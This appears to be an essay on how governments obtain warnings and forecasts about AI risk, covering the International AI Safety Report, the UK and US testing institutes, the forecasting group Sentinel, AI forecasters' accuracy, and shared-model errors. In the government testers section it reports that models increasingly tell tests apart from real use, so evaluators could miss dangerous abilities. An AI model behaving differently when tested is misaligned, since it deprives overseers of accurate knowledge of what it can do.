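| What a network supplies | Example | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|
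| Early notice | A tester tells a colleague about an alarming result the same day | Sentinel's news monitoring |
| A probability | Kokotajlo gives the Senate a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 | AI forecasters |
| An interpretation | Witnesses explain to senators how that could go wrong | The *International AI Safety Report* |
| Private information | METR studies Anthropic's internal data | The UK AI Security Institute |
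| People, quickly | Staff at rival companies gather over 1,000 signatures for one letter | Nothing reliable yet |

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Nigeria and the United Nations, nominated members of its advisory panel. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is not on the published list.

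About 30 people write the report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then a full draft goes for comment to the panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept, so no government has a veto. A Kenyan or Brazilian minister can cite the report without worrying about its writers' connections, because her own government nominated one of the advisers, and no informal network can give her that assurance.

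However, many of the same people take part. The writers included Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, and Eli Lifland and Marius Hobbhahn were among the informal reviewers. But Sayash Kapoor, who thinks extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, was also a writer, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. The network's members had to work with some of their best-informed critics, which seldom happens in informal conversations among friends.

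The *International AI Safety Report* is slow. The first edition came out in January 2025, and by October its team had decided to add shorter updates between editions. Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) that AI was moving too quickly for one publication a year and could change significantly within months or even weeks. The second edition still dated quickly. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By April, METR's time horizon at 80% success, probably the closest comparable measure, had reached three hours.

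Bengio and colleagues also make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may get stuck with rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. Staying neutral presumably makes it easier for countries with very different policies to take part, but officials who accept the analysis must look elsewhere for a plan. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that the gap between AI's progress and efforts to manage its risks is for policymakers to address.

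The second edition drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for its probabilities and scenarios. An official who reads it for a forecast is therefore partly getting the network's views second-hand, though those views have been reviewed much more thoroughly than advice given over the phone would be.

### Government testers

A government institute can see things the report's writers can't, because companies let it test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute has done this testing well. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the documents that OpenAI published alongside GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published alongside Mythos and Fable. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, and none from its American counterpart.

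The institute also has access to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. An alarming test result could reach the top of the British government within a day, and someone there would understand it. Public servants would then be giving a minister most of what she might want from an informal network.

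But the institute has no regulatory powers, and it can test only what companies agree to show it. Testing is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

The American centre, where Paul Christiano was head of AI safety, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

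In June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Trump's executive order on testing (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The centre kept testing models but still wasn't publishing its assessments in November.

Its tests don't seem to have mattered much inside the government either, so official status evidently doesn't make a body trusted, even by the government that created it. According to Transformer, the centre apparently examined one of Anthropic's models only days before export controls from the Commerce Department, the centre's parent department, took the model offline. Yet the decision resulted from a struggle between people with influence over the president, including David Sacks, Scott Bessent and several business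 leaders.

The White House then moved to oversee the centre more directly. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told Associated Press that by November the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings that embarrass the industry will be softened or buried, while others think the centre will gain prominence and perhaps money.

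A tester who briefs the president and publishes nothing might serve him very well but would be no use to Congress, state governments or hospitals that need to know what a model can do. In August five Democratic senators called the government's way of restricting models "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for an explanation, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

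More money would help CAISI, but it would not stop a president from dismissing the centre's head. Its budget has been $10 million for three years running, and Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the people it needs could easily earn more in private companies. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year, although Obernolte thinks it will need closer to $100 million.

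This is a good reason to have testers outside government as well as inside it. The White House can't fire METR's president. Anthropic can end METR's access to its models, but it would have more trouble refusing access to the government, which can ban its exports. A finding is harder to suppress if both kinds of tester have seen it.

### Sentinel

Sentinel, a small organisation that Nuño Sempere co-leads, tried to build both an early-warning service and an emergency team. It was Sempere's cheaper revival of ALERT, a more ambitious proposal that Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech had designed to be prestigious and well funded, but which never materialised. According to Sentinel's history of the project, Sempere and another forecaster, Misha Yagudin, had foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead. They made about $19,000 on prediction markets, but were disappointed that they hadn't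 been able to help enough people leave in time. Sempere had also grown more doubtful about long-range AI forecasts, because a forecaster may not know which question to ask.

He designed Sentinel to work in four steps:

1. Software searches the news continuously, and language models sort through millions of items a week for signs of a coming catastrophe. If something looks urgent, the software emails the forecasters.
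2. The forecasters judge what the news means and give probabilities for what might follow. A different forecaster leads the team each week.
3. Sentinel sends its readers a weekly brief.
4. If a large catastrophe becomes much more likely, an emergency team meets to decide what to do.

Recruiting for the fourth step was difficult. ALERT had a list of people willing to serve as reservists, but when its organisers asked them to sign up again with Sentinel, most did not, perhaps because they had agreed to help ALERT and had no particular reason to help Sentinel. Sempere eventually found nine people he considered highly capable. An informal network has an advantage here because its members already respond to each other's requests for help.

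Sentinel partially convened the team during and after Iranian strikes on Israel. Its forecasters had anticipated the attack a week before and again the day before. The team learned how to meet faster next time but took no action. This is a mild failure at most, because nine volunteers could probably have done little about a missile attack between two states. Sentinel's preferred model is VaccinateCA, a volunteer project that told Californians where to find spare COVID-19 vaccine doses when no official had that job. Volunteers can achieve a lot when a problem needs information or organisation, but much less when it needs an army or a court order.

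Sentinel's emergency response work had largely lapsed by late 2025. In *Sentinel*, an appeal to donors, Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere (2025) put the organisation's total spending at about $300,000 a year. They had raised about $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget, and none of it was for emergency response.

| Part of Sentinel | Spending in November 2025 | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | About $85,000 a year for five part-timers | $264,000 a year |
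| Software | Half an engineer's time and about $500 a month for AI models | Three engineers and $50,000 for AI models |
| Alert system for volunteers | None | $130,000 to build it and run it for a year |
| Head of emergency response | None | $150,000 a year |
| Cash for emergencies | None | $100,000 |
| Practice drills | None | $45,000 for three |

The four emergency items add up to $425,000, far less than governments spend on preparing for disasters. But donors could reasonably ask what the money would buy, because the emergency team had met only once, with some members missing, and had done nothing, while the forecasters' work is visible every week.

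Sentinel still describes itself as both a foresight team and an emergency response team, but judging by the 2025 appeal, it is mainly a foresight team. Its newsletter had 3,936 subscribers, and its readers included people in the US government, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.178, about what a calibrated forecaster would get by giving a probability of 77% every time. Sur and Sempere admit they don't know what to compare this score with, because it depends on how hard the questions were.

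They also write that plenty of people already cultivate contacts in Washington and San Francisco, and that Sentinel would rather inform those people than cultivate such contacts itself. So even an organisation that set out to handle emergencies now relies on the informal network to act on its warnings.

### How good AI forecasters have become

An AI forecaster is usually a language model with extra software that makes it research a question before giving a probability. On 5 September 2026, one won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an AI winning at 15%. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang built the winner, spending under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups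 that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The cup shows that a good AI forecaster is cheap to build, but it is a weaker test of whether AI beats the best people, because they may not enter. Metaculus also directly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

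| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap between the two teams is not statistically significant. If they were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

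The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar result on its own test, ForecastBench. In July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one, from the British start-up Cassi, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do now.

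Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. The complaint is fair, because teamwork and frequent updating helped a lot in the randomised experiments of 2011 to 2013. It applies less to the Metaculus comparison, which uses fresh forecasts from professionals every season.

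AI forecasters are clearly cheaper than human ones. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. In July the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and put the chance at 7%, with reasons and 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

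At that price, a ministry could ask hundreds of questions a week and investigate whichever answers changed. This would improve early warning, because AI forecasters also read material that would take people days to read. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the start-up Preseen, describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitoring Vatican newsletters for another. But the system can't read the passages Anthropic blacked out of METR's study, so it doesn't replace people with private information.

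It is an open question whether AI will become much better than people at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error comes from chance. The tie fits that prediction so far. Alexander expects us to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

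### Forecasting what a policy would cause

Forecasting contests mostly cover what will happen, but a minister more often needs to know what would happen if she took a particular action. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* why a good contest record doesn't settle whether AI can predict that.

The easier version is a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a serious AI accident next year if the government requires safety tests. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted in November thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reported Cassi's reply that it was confident in its conditional forecasts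 and already sold them to institutions. Those sales are evidence of demand, but we would need accuracy scores to know whether the forecasts are good.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose that half of all years are dangerous and half are calm, and that safety tests make accidents less likely in both.

| Kind of year | Chance the government requires tests | Accident risk with tests | Accident risk without tests |
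|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Calm | 20% | 4% | 8% |

The government mostly requires tests in dangerous years, so the chance of an accident in a year when it requires them is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 4%, or about 25%. In a year when it doesn't, the chance is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 8%, or about 14%. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who compared them would wrongly conclude that testing causes accidents. She needs a causal forecast, which compares the same mixture of years with and without tests. The risk would be 17% with testing every year and 24% with no testing.

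An AI forecaster could get closer to the causal answer by making a separate forecast for each combination of factors a year might have, then combining the forecasts. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. Paying people to forecast them all would be too expensive, but a machine could do it at modest cost. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor, and nobody can rerun the year to check whether it did.

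The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect. If the AI does much worse on causal questions than on ordinary ones about the game, officials should expect a similar weakness in the real world. A good result would be less conclusive, because the game's rules are fixed and known.

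AI forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated it every year. In the summer they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of mathematics problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of 2026, and AI has since solved one. AI specialists have made smaller errors, so for now a government that replaced its specialists with AI forecasters would probably get worse forecasts about AI.

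### Who would believe the machine

Even if these problems were solved and any official could get an accurate forecast for $8, she would still have to persuade other people to act on it. De Neufville suggests in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than producing them.

Alexander gives some reasons why people might trust AI forecasters more than human ones. Many people distrust a human who says 11% because it sounds too exact, but they expect that precision from a machine. A well-known AI forecaster could also build a public track record, whereas few people can name a single superforecaster. But he doubts that politicians will listen, since people already repeat false claims every day that they could check with an AI in seconds.

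His own reaction is a good example. He asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with technical checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. Many people in his movement have been putting money and effort into such a treaty. He decided the question was probably one these systems don't handle well and kept his hopes, though he admitted this looked bad. He may be right, given how superforecasters have done on AI. But he set aside an unwelcome forecast despite having championed forecasting for years, and a minister whose policy is at stake will find that even easier.

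Some reluctance to rely on AI forecasters is healthy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an official who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and that the forecaster has to supply the explanation. AI forecasters do write out their reasons, which helps. But a minister defending an expensive rule in parliament will still need someone who can judge those reasons, and she will probably ask one of the few people she already trusts.

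Somebody also has to choose the question. The answer to "Will AI cause a disaster by June?" could be 1% or 60%, depending on what counts as a disaster. Whoever writes the definition has a lot of influence over what the minister hears, and she may not notice that influence because the number will seem to come from a neutral machine.

Someone also has to bring people together to respond to a forecast. If an AI forecaster put the chance of a major cyberattack this weekend at 40%, someone would have to call the power companies, the AI company and the police, and they would have to answer. An official with a legal duty to make those calls, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, would be better than someone who knows them through a friend.

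### One model, many users

Inexpensive AI forecasts could also make shared errors worse, because many governments might rely on the same model. Suppose twenty governments use one model to estimate the chance that a new AI system could shut down a power grid. The estimate is 2% because it leaves out one important test, and all twenty governments relax. If each had asked a different engineer, a few of the engineers would probably have known about the test and raised the alarm.

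Running the same model again gives little protection against its errors, and switching to a rival may not give much more. AI forecasters from different start-ups mostly use the same few companies' language models and read the same websites. Alexander found it encouraging that two systems gave 7% and 8.8% for the common cold, but they might have agreed because they shared blind spots. In the summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best. This was partly because many of the extra bots were bad forecasters, but it shows that adding more bots doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

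AI forecasters also commonly draw on prediction markets. Good Judgment points out that when ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 the market's prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. The model had learned to copy the market, which is a sensible way to score well but doesn't help when the market is wrong. In September 2025, a week before a US interest rate decision, another AI system put the chance of a cut below 90%, while the market was in the low 90s. According to its output, it was relying on market prices. Superforecasters stayed at 100% and were right. They had at least formed their own view, though one decision proves little and a forecaster who gives chances of 100% will eventually be wrong.

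Alexander hopes that prediction markets will settle disagreements between AI forecasters, because the best forecasters will win the others' money. This works if the forecasters bring different evidence. If most of them start from the market price, the price will largely reflect forecasts that were based on it.

Human forecasters won't necessarily supply the missing independence. Many already use AI for research, and one who works at the start-up Mantic treats his company's system like another professional on the team. A minister who consults an AI system, a superforecaster and a think-tank analyst may get three answers that all rely on the same model.
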